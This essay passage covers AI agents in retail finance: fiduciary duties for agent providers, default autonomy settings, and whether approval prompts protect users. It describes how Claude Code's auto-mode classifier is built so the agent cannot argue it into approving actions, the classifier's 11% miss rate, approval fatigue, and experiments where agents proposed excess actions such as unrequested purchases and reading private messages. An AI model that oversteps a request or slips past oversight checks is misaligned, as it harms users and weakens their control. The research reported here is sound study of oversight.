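In July 2023 the SEC, then under Gary Gensler, proposed a rule aimed directly at this sort of conflict. It would have stopped brokers and advisers from using predictive technology to influence investors for the firm's benefit and to the investor's detriment, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Brokers' apps had begun to use notifications, rankings and game-like features to prompt trades, and the SEC worried that firms could tune such features to each customer.

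A firm would have had to work through several steps:

1. Evaluate each covered technology that it used, or might foreseeably use, when interacting with investors, and identify any conflict of interest.
2. Determine whether the conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.
4. Keep written policies and records of the evaluations.

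Disclosure wouldn't have been enough at the third step, which made the proposal stricter than Regulation Best Interest and, on this point, than an adviser's fiduciary duty. The proposal also counted trading at the firm's discretion as an interaction with the investor, so it would have covered an agent that bought shares overnight without sending a message, if a broker or adviser ran the agent. In the formula for ranking products, the firm would have had to set *w* to zero or show that the commission didn't change the result in a way that harmed the investor.

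The proposal's weakness was its breadth. *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations* notes that it covered any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" that guided or predicted investors' behaviour. An ordinary retirement calculator might therefore have qualified. Robinhood urged the SEC to withdraw the rule, objecting that it would burden ordinary technology and discourage tools that help small investors. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, complained that its broad and prescriptive burdens could chill innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

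On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency doesn't intend to issue final rules on any of them. Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* reports that most observers had already doubted the new commission would adopt them, and that any future attempt has to begin with a new proposal and public comment. Less than a year after the withdrawal, Public launched its agents and Robinhood opened its accounts to other companies' agents.

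The industry's fair point about calculators was a reason to narrow the proposal. The SEC could have limited it to software that ranks products for a customer or trades on its own. Even the full proposal would have missed much of the present market because it applied only to brokers and investment advisers. An agent provider registered as neither could have kept ranking funds by commission until someone established that it had to register.

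### The case for treating agent providers as fiduciaries

Several scholars argue that agents should come with fiduciary duties whatever a provider's registration status. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, makes the case for conversational AI, and Lange for assistants that people use over a long period. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law and economics of agency, the study of what goes wrong when one person acts for another. Together their arguments have roughly this form:

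1. A party owes fiduciary duties if it has discretion over another person's important interests, that person can't protect those interests alone, and the party has undertaken to act for them.
2. Agent providers have this discretion, because they control how the agent is trained, what it remembers and how it ranks options.
3. Users can't protect themselves, because they can't inspect any of this.
4. By offering a product that presents itself as acting for the user, a provider undertakes to act in the user's interest.
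5. Providers therefore owe their users fiduciary duties.

Kolt's paper mainly supports the second and third premises. He finds that AI agents raise the same problems as human agents, in that they have more information than the people they act for, have discretion, and may have divided loyalties. The third premise also follows because judging an investment agent by its returns is difficult and could take a century.

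Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Employers have considerable control over their workers' lives without being their fiduciaries, and Lange accepts that discretion alone isn't enough. There must also be evidence that the provider undertook to act for the user. Lange finds that evidence in a product design that invites reliance, even if the terms of service include a disclaimer. Lange considers what the assistant is for, how much the user discloses to it and how long the provider expects people to use it. A general assistant that someone has customised and used for months would already qualify.

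Erickson relies more on agents' resemblance to people, arguing that an agent that converses like a trusted adviser should carry an adviser's responsibilities. Resemblance is a weaker basis for duties when agents spend money. A command-line trading program with no name or personality can lose the saver's $10,000 as easily as a personable one, and a provider could escape the duty by making its agent less personable. The authority the user gives the agent is a better basis. Someone who gives an agent a card and permission to buy on their behalf has done what people do when they appoint a human agent, and human agents have long owed their principals loyalty.

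Courts seldom find a fiduciary relationship in an ordinary sale of software, so the argument for fiduciary duties is more about what providers ought to owe than about what a judge would order today. It is strongest for agents with discretion over money and weakest for those that only carry out precise instructions.

Lange derives four duties from the relationship. The duties of loyalty and care resemble an American investment adviser's, but care also requires the developer to find out about harm. A developer that could detect a harmful pattern across its users but doesn't look for one breaches this duty, even if no single user could have noticed the pattern. Candour requires the developer to tell users about material changes, such as a new model, before they take effect. Good faith limits the reasons for which the developer may make those changes.

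Under this account, a conflict can breach loyalty without causing any loss. Lange compares this to a trustee investing trust money in her own venture, which is a breach even if the venture succeeds. The developer must eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralise it if it can't, and stop the conflicted activity if neither is possible. The first two steps match the SEC's abandoned proposal, and the third goes beyond it.

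Lange thinks conflicts of interest are harder to neutralise in AI advice than in human advice, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas engagement may be part of what developers train a model to achieve. This is a serious problem for a model's manner and its readiness to agree with users, but less so for paid placement, because a provider can leave commissions out of the data its agent uses to choose, or refuse them altogether, without waiting for better training methods.

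### Objections to fiduciary agents

Software can't owe a duty because it has no legal personality and no money to pay damages, and Erickson expects critics to object that an agent is a tool like a hammer. Erickson replies that the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent, and Lange assigns it to whoever has the relevant control. If one company trains the model and another decides how it ranks funds, each is responsible for its own part. This answers the objection for hosted products, but it works less well for a model that a user downloads and modifies, a case Lange leaves open.

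Placing the duty on a company also changes what a court or regulator would examine. A human adviser can explain why she chose a fund, though perhaps not truthfully. With an agent, the better evidence is the provider's training objectives, ranking rules and tests. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal agents, such as incentive pay, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on systems that very quickly make decisions nobody can interpret. A duty on the company's design choices avoids part of this difficulty because people make those choices slowly and leave records.

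A harder objection is that one company serves millions of users whose interests conflict. Suppose a man will accept $8,000 for his car, a woman will pay up to $9,000 for it, and both use agents from the same provider. Every extra dollar he gets comes from her. A lawyer could not normally negotiate for both of them, but a popular provider will often be on both sides of a sale.

Lange raises conflicts between users and leaves them for later work. Financial law already has part of an answer, because investment advisers also have many clients who want the same scarce investments. The SEC allows an adviser to divide a promising investment unequally if it discloses its method and can still act in each client's best interest. A provider whose agents represent both a buyer and a seller could likewise keep their negotiating limits in separate systems, give both sides equally capable models and publish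 its rules. Selling a better negotiator to subscribers on an expensive plan would be harder to justify, because the provider would profit from the conflict.

Lange also acknowledges an older objection that Lina Khan and David Pozen raised against similar duties for social media platforms. They argued that a company whose business depends on exploiting its users can't be loyal to them just because the law calls it a fiduciary, and that the label might take the place of stronger measures. The objection is powerful against a free agent funded by advertising, but weaker against one that earns only a flat subscription from its users, because that business model is much more like an adviser's.

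The last difficulty is that loyalty to a person's wishes can conflict with loyalty to their welfare. Suppose the saver hears about a rally and tells the agent to put the whole $10,000 into one semiconductor company. Placing the order would follow the saver's wishes, but loyalty to their welfare might mean refusing, because retirement is three years away and most of their other savings are committed to the roof.

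Erickson wants a fiduciary agent to behave like an adviser, not a moral authority. It would refuse to help with serious wrongdoing or self-harm but could still give a smoker information about vaping. Cases in between would depend partly on how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects other people. Erickson admits the line is difficult to draw.

In law, a human agent generally has to follow the principal's lawful instructions, while a trustee must use independent judgement for the beneficiary. An AI agent for a competent adult should normally follow instructions too. It could warn the saver once, mentioning the retirement date and the roof, and then place the order. When an instruction leaves a choice open, as "grow this, nothing crazy" does, the agent should choose what best serves the saver's welfare. For the widower with memory loss, it should act more like a trustee, preferably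 with a relative involved.

Giving providers a broad power to overrule users for their own good would create a new conflict of interest. A provider that earns fees on a saver's balance could block a withdrawal and claim to be protecting the saver. Lange would require developers to meet a higher standard of justification when they change a product based on their own view of users' welfare, and to offer users an alternative setting where possible.

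### Whether such duties change outcomes

The best evidence comes from annuities, contracts with an insurance company that people often buy to save for retirement. The insurer usually pays the broker a commission for the sale.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, compares annuity sales in neighbouring counties on either side of American state borders. Courts in only some states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty under common law. Registered investment advisers are fiduciaries everywhere, so the economists used them to account for other differences between the two sides. Customers of brokers with a fiduciary duty bought annuities whose risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher.

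That is worth $25 a year on $10,000. If the money would otherwise grow by 5% a year, the saver would have about $390 more after ten years. The duty also had a drawback, because fewer broker firms sold these annuities where it applied. Firms leaving the market could explain some of the improvement, but the economists argue that the advice also got better.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang, 2022) found that insurers typically paid brokers more for selling worse variable annuities, which had higher expenses and poorer investment options. Sales responded several times as strongly to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the US Department of Labor issued a rule in 2016 that would hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52%. Brokers moved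 towards cheaper products, and insurers offered more of them.

Egan, Ge and Tang estimate that investors gained overall but not equally. Their evidence is weaker than a border comparison in one respect, because the rule affected the whole country at once and sales of variable annuities were already under pressure. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so their results also provide little evidence of how it would have worked over a decade.

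Brokers reported a larger loss of access to advice than the border comparison suggests. Deloitte surveyed 21 financial firms for *The DOL Fiduciary Rule* (2017), which the securities industry's trade association commissioned. Just over half had limited or stopped giving brokerage advice on retirement accounts, which affected about 10.2 million accounts. The association opposed the rule, so it had reason to publicise the figure. Many of these customers could move to an account with a yearly fee or invest without advice, so not all of them lost help altogether. But a yearly fee can be a bad deal for someone with $10,000 who makes two trades a year.

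Agents would probably change the trade-off between loyalty and access to advice. A human adviser has to spend time on each client to meet the duty, which makes small accounts unprofitable. Most of the cost of a loyal agent comes from designing, testing and auditing one system, so a provider with ten million users can spread that cost across them. A $5 million annual audit would cost that provider 50 cents per user, while a start-up with 20,000 users would pay $250 per user. Savers might keep access to cheap advice but have fewer providers to choose from. A regulator could limit that effect by requiring less of small providers whose agents handle small sums, or by running standard tests, open to any provider, that check whether an agent steers users in return for payment.

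## Defaults and the autonomy users end up giving

A provider that takes no commissions still has to decide how much its agent may do before the user ever opens the settings menu. A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it, and the default effect is the difference it makes to what people end up with:

Default effect = share using an option when it is the default − share using it when it is not

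Smith, Goldstein and Johnson wrote in 2013 that default effects are "both powerful and law-like", a line that White and colleagues (2021) quote before questioning it. If that is true of AI agents, a simple argument follows:

1. Most users keep the autonomy level that a product starts them on.
2. The provider chooses that level, unless a regulator does.
3. Whoever sets the default therefore largely decides how much users delegate.

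The argument needs more than its first premise, because people may keep a default they would have chosen anyway. Suppose an agent asks before each purchase by default, and 80% of its users leave it that way. If 70% of all users would have picked that setting from a menu with nothing preselected, the default changed the outcome for only 10%. If 20% would have picked it, the default changed the outcome for 60%.

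### Effort, implied advice and reference points

Researchers usually explain the default effect in three ways. One is effort, since changing a setting takes time and people put it off or forget. Another is implied advice, since people assume that whoever chose the default thinks it is best for them. The default can also act as a reference point, so that people judge an alternative by what they would gain and lose by switching, and they tend to give the losses more weight.

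All three could affect how much autonomy users give an agent. A user who finds approval prompts annoying may never look for the setting that turns them off. A new user may assume that a company that lets its agent buy things without asking has checked that this is safe. And users may see a change from the default as a loss, either of convenience if purchases were automatic or of control if they required approval.

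The explanations suggest different remedies. A more prominent switch helps people who keep the default because changing it takes effort, but does little for those who read the default as advice. For them, the provider would have to explain why it chose the setting and whom it doesn't suit.

### Pension enrolment

The best-known evidence comes from American 401(k) workplace pensions. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that began enrolling new employees unless they opted out. Fifteen months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new hires and 11 points higher across the company, according to a later chapter by Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick.

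Many of the new participants also kept the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. In a passage quoted by Econlib, they warn that automatic enrolment might lower total savings after a few years. Although a default can enrol people who would have saved nothing, it can also reduce saving by people who would otherwise have chosen to save more.

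Later research found much smaller effects on how much people save. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The policies applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the economists compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after their firm's change with 55,937 hired in the year before it.

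Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies encouraged, suggested that saving rose by an average of 2.6% of income. Over a longer period, and with a fuller account of what happened to the money, the increase was 0.6%. For someone earning $50,000, that is $300 a year instead of $1,300.

Choi and colleagues give four main reasons for the difference:

- Employees who weren't enrolled automatically raised their contributions over time and closed much of the gap.
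- Many employees declined the automatic increases. Across 21 plans, only 43% accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.
- Many left before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
- Departing employees withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts.

Pension withdrawals have no close equivalent in an agent's settings, but the way the other employees caught up does. If users who start with approval prompts gradually turn them off, an agent's default may have a large effect in the first month and a small one after a year. Employees who changed jobs also started again at the new employer's starting rate, much as users who switch agents start again with the new product's default.

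Acceptance of the automatic increases also varied between groups of plans. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, 60% to 63% of employees accepted them. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates of the increases may have been more noticeable in their own sample. If so, people leave a default more often when something draws their attention to it.

### The dispute over average effects

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with a total of 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. A standard conversion turns an effect of this kind, written *d*, into a change in the odds that someone picks the option:

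ln(odds ratio) = *d* × π/√3 = 0.68 × 1.81 ≈ 1.23

Making an option the default multiplies the odds that people choose it by about 3.4. If half of people would choose it anyway, the default raises that share to about 77%. That 27-point increase fits the 27% that Columbia Business School gives for choices between two options in its summary of the research.

The effect of defaults varied widely around the average. Several of the studies found no significant effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose that option. According to figures cited by White and colleagues, sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation between the results. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and they worked better when people saw them as advice or as the status quo.

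Time pressure may also matter. In the four main experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, one with a nationally representative sample, defaults had a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly and little or none when they had longer. Someone setting up an agent because a flight is about to sell out is probably more like the hurried participants.

A wider dispute concerns nudges, such as defaults, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and, after a correction to their data, reported an average effect of 0.43 for all nudges. They had found 0.62 for defaults alone. They also noticed that small studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of publication bias, in which successful experiments are published more often than failures.

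Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages the results of several models of publication bias. The overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. They estimated defaults only as part of a group of "structure" nudges, which also includes changes to the range of options, their consequences and the effort they take. The table applies the same conversion to each estimate.

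| Estimate | *d* | Share choosing the option, if half would anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 77% |
| Defaults, Mertens and colleagues | 0.62 | 75% |
| Structure nudges, corrected by Maier and colleagues | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 55% (50% to 69%) |
| All nudges, corrected by Maier and colleagues | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 52% (50% to 56%) |

The corrected figure for structure nudges is too uncertain to show that defaults don't work. The data were about equally likely whether or not such nudges have an average effect. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the figure rose to 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. For nudges in finance, they found an average effect of zero and no sign that some nudges worked better than others, but that category mixes defaults with other techniques.

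Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found average effects close to zero after correcting for bias. They made an exception for defaults, where they said it may be reasonable to expect large and consistent effects. They based this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exception isn't separate evidence.

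Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the corrections. The models assume that the true effects of different nudges spread symmetrically around their average. An average near zero then implies that almost as many nudges backfire as succeed, yet 91% of the estimates in the data are positive. For both to be true, researchers must have left a large number of negative results unpublished. But most nudges may instead have small positive effects and a few large ones, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

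This is a good objection to the headline that nudges don't work. Replication Index is less persuasive when it points out that the positive effects in the two models it examines still average 0.26 and 0.44. The positive half of any symmetrical spread around zero has a positive average, so these figures mainly show that nudges differ and don't help predict which will succeed. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, had already argued that an average across such different interventions means little, with or without a correction.

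So neither 0.68 nor 0.04 is a safe forecast for an agent's autonomy level. A single field experiment on a digital product that people use every day is more informative.

### The search engine experiment

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google. The economists randomly assigned participants to a control group or one of several treatments. A browser extension recorded participants' searches for two months after the experiment began.

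One group had to choose a default search engine and got help setting it up. Only 1.2% of the group's Google users switched to Microsoft's Bing, which means few had stayed with Google just because they hadn't got round to changing. Of the much smaller number of Bing users, 14% switched to Google.

Another group was offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, and was not told what to do afterwards. Of the Google users in this group, 81% accepted. After a week, 66% of their searches were still on Bing, falling to 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

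These people had preferred Google when the experiment began, and they were free to go back after two days. In the exit survey, 38% of those still using Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Since 46% of those who had accepted the offer were still using Bing after two months, this suggests that roughly a fifth of all who accepted stayed because of forgetfulness or laziness.

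In the economists' model of these choices, the cost of switching is close to zero, but 34% of users are persistently inattentive. Making switching easier makes no difference to these users, because they aren't thinking about it. The model also predicts that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave consumers worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many would stay with a search engine they liked less.

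The other reason people stayed is that using Bing improved their opinion of it. A default can therefore change what people want as well as what they do. This could also happen with agents, though users learn less from experience with them. Users can see a poor search result immediately, but an agent's rare errors can take much longer to show up. Someone who starts with an agent that acts alone may come to trust it before seeing how it fails.

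The experiment is a limited guide to defaults in general. Participants were better educated and richer than the American average, they took surveys for money, and they agreed to the new default in return for a payment. Someone who installs an agent and never sees the setting might be even less likely to change it.

### How Claude Code users left their default

The best data on agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before doing either, so new users started as approvers on the five-level scale.

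Many users didn't keep the default settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a command. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

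These numbers would be close to zero if people simply kept the autonomy level they were given. A large share of users can abandon a default within months, and these users moved towards more autonomy. Anthropic's default of asking for approval did not determine how much they delegated.

However, the figures are weaker evidence against a default effect than they look. The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a single command, and three-quarters of sessions didn't start in the mode that skips prompts. The figures also describe behaviour under only one default. For example, if 25% of sessions skip approval when users have to choose that option, but 75% would skip it by default, the default effect is 50 points. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, a sizeable minority of new employees joined the pension without automatic enrolment, and automatic enrolment still raised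 participation by 48 points.

The rise from 20% to 40% may also overstate how much people changed their minds. The February study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who work this way may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Anthropic says that part of the rise may reflect users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

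Many users who stopped approving each action seem to have supervised the agent instead by watching it work and stepping in when they disliked what they saw. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

### Why developers may be a poor guide

Claude Code's users differ from retail users in ways that should make them quicker to change a default setting. Most use it to write software, and changing a tool's settings is an ordinary part of that work. Another Anthropic analysis, which covered about 235,000 people, found that they use it for an average of 20 hours a week. On Anthropic's service for developers who build their own agents, software accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, while finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most.

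How often the default prompts the user may matter even more. Suppose each approval prompt has a 1% chance of annoying a user enough that they turn prompts off. After *n* prompts, the share of users still on the default is 0.99ⁿ.

| Agent | Prompts | Share still on the default |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, 50 prompts a day, after two days | 100 | 37% |
| Investment agent, four trades a month, after a year | 48 | 62% |
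| Shopping agent, two purchases a month, after a year | 24 | 79% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real users differ in patience. But the same person could abandon a coding agent's default within days and keep a shopping agent's default for years. Anthropic says developers using its agent are prompted to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and few households could afford that many purchases.

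Leaving the default was also easy. Claude Code's prompts offered a way to stop similar prompts, and pressing Shift+Tab switches between modes. A retail user may instead have to find the right page in an app's settings. Retail users' mistakes are also harder to undo, since a saver can't reverse a trade at the old price the way a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. That should make retail users more reluctant to turn approval off. Their reluctance would look like a strong default effect even if it reflected a real preference for control.

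These differences apply mainly to defaults that interrupt people. When an agent acts alone by default, its user gets no prompts to tire of and no regular reminder that another setting exists. The users whom Allcott and colleagues moved to Bing saw it every time they searched, yet many of those who stayed forgot to switch back. An autonomous default is therefore likely to last longer than a manual one, especially if nothing visibly goes wrong.

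The argument that the default largely decides how much people delegate is therefore doubtful for heavy users whose agent keeps asking permission, but much more plausible for occasional users whose agent starts out acting alone. The saver with $10,000, who might check the account once a month, is closer to an occasional user.

### The new default of August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its paid individual plans and its Team plan. The new default, auto mode, replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

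1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, and so do edits inside the user's project.
2. A separate AI classifier examines everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.
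4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over the approvals.

Under this default, the user starts out observing the agent's actions instead of approving them. Anthropic argues that the automated check is at least as safe as the average user clicking through prompts. Whether users keep the setting is a separate question.

After the change, users who had never set a default got a notice, and their new sessions started in auto mode. Those who had set a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. Nothing changed where a Team administrator had fixed the setting. For large organisations and developers using Claude through cloud services, auto mode stayed optional at first, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too.

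The new default thus applied to people who had expressed no preference, the group that should be most likely to keep whatever setting they are given. Some may have been content with approval prompts, and others may not have known they had a choice.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This matters more for retail users because many people use those apps for email, calendars and documents and never write code. Before the change, Anthropic said users could set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user could let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sent an invitation.

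Anthropic appears not to have published how many people kept auto mode after either change. Its August announcement relies on data from before the switch. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). But those customers had chosen auto mode, and they may already have been more productive or had more suitable work, so the comparison can't show how the setting affects people who get it by default.

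Anthropic could get a reasonable estimate of the default's effect from records it presumably has. Choi and colleagues compared employees hired just before and just after a pension default changed, and the company could do the same with accounts opened in the weeks around 14 August. If 30% of the earlier group had ended up in auto mode by mid-September and 80% of the later group were still in it, the default effect would be 50 percentage points. The comparison would have to stop at mid-September or exclude earlier users who were later asked about switching, since that question is also a nudge. On 7 August, Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the automated check, which could have attracted some people to auto mode regardless of the default.

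### A test on ordinary users

Even an unbiased estimate from Claude Code would apply mainly to developers. To measure how defaults affect ordinary users, a provider of a shopping or investment agent could randomly assign new customers to three groups. In the first, the agent would ask before every purchase unless the user changed the setting. In the second, it would buy without asking, up to a cap of perhaps $50 a week. Users in the third would have to choose between those two settings during set-up, with neither preselected. The cap, the explanation and the route to the settings page would be the same for every group.

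The difference between the first two groups in how many people let the agent buy alone is the default effect. The group that had to choose shows which default is closer to what people say they want. The test wouldn't need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, when about half of people use the setting, each group needs roughly this many users:

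*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / δ²

For a difference of 10 percentage points, *n* is 392 users per group. If 30% of users stopped using the agent before the study ended, the provider would have to recruit about 560 for each group, which a large provider could do in an afternoon.

The test should run for at least six months, because the pension and search engine effects both shrank with time. It should also record how much money the agent spent without approval, since a default might change the setting for many people but the spending for only a few. Automatic enrolment similarly had a large effect on who joined the pension but a modest one on how much they saved.

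At the end, the provider could ask every participant which setting their agent was using, then show them the answer and let them choose again. People who knew their setting and kept it probably wanted it. If many people in the automatic group thought their agent was still asking permission, the default would have set their agent's autonomy without their knowledge.

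## Whether approval prompts protect users

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. A regulator worried about inexperienced users might require their agents to ask about everything, on the theory that people who see each action will stop the bad ones. How well this works depends on how many bad actions they refuse. Take the earlier example of 20 unreviewed payments with an expected loss of $40. If *c* is the share of wrong payments that the user refuses:

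Expected loss = $40 × (1 − *c*)

The earlier figure of $10 was based on the assumption that the user would catch three in four. Two experiments published in August 2026 measured how often people refuse, and their results differ widely.

### Yan's experiment with everyday tasks

The experiment closest to retail use is in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans.

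Eleven of the proposed actions were necessary for the user's request. The other seven went beyond it: phoning the airport, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly about the trip, deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages.

Yan compared three designs. One group of users approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven excess actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions outside those categories ran automatically.

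| Design | People | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Review by a model, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The user-written rules did worst. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the excess than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

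People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the agent asked. Every attempt to read private information was excess, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose one. When the agent asked, people usually said yes. Users approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead under the rules, and the other 15 ran under "allow".

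In 56 cases, the agent asked about an excess action that the participant had said minutes earlier it should never take, and participants approved 24 of these actions. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs.

Even so, the prompts helped. An agent with no check would have carried out all seven excess actions in the script, while people who were asked to approve every action stopped about four on average. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since "excess" only means that the user hadn't asked for the action. For example, 30 of these 34 people let the agent phone the airport, which would do little harm. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the excess actions instead of 40%.

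The experiment can't show that writing rules made people more permissive, because the designs also differed in when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts they saw. People who wrote rules also saw only the actions their rules sent back to them. Their "never" rules had already removed some of the actions they were most likely to refuse, which may have raised the approval rate for the rest.

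Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the results were similar without them. No group had an automated reviewer that could refuse an action by itself, so the experiment doesn't compare people's judgement with software's. Participants didn't risk their own money or messages, which may be why people who approved every action averaged only eight seconds per decision.

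### Approvals and refusals in Claude Code

Coding agents ask for approval far more often. According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are safe. Plans are also more a matter of taste, so someone who rejects one may prefer another approach.

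Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because the correct response was known. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six commands that the automated review would have allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

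Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated review performed equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same person over time. They still fit what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects, so a dangerous command threatened nothing they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which should, if anything, have made them more careful. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, accepts that constant confirmation prompts don't keep people safe. But he wants more independent evidence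 for the automated alternative, and notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Independent survey data suggest that attention to approval prompts varies between people and with the risk of the action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

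The $40 expected loss would fall to $16 if users refused wrong payments as often as Yan's participants refused excess actions when they saw every one. At the testers' rate, it would fall only to $35. Neither rate transfers directly to an investment agent. Approving four trades a month won't tire the saver with $10,000 as 50 prompts in a session might. But judging whether a semiconductor fund suits someone three years from retirement is harder than noticing a lounge pass that nobody requested.

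### Errors that attentive users miss

People can also miss defects in an agent's work even when they review it carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding work done by agents. They ran tests and inspected results but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

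People can also miss an agent's errors in everyday tasks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to use an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers later had 12 people test a clearer display of the agent's work. They found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies are small, but they make it doubtful that a better display alone would solve the problem.

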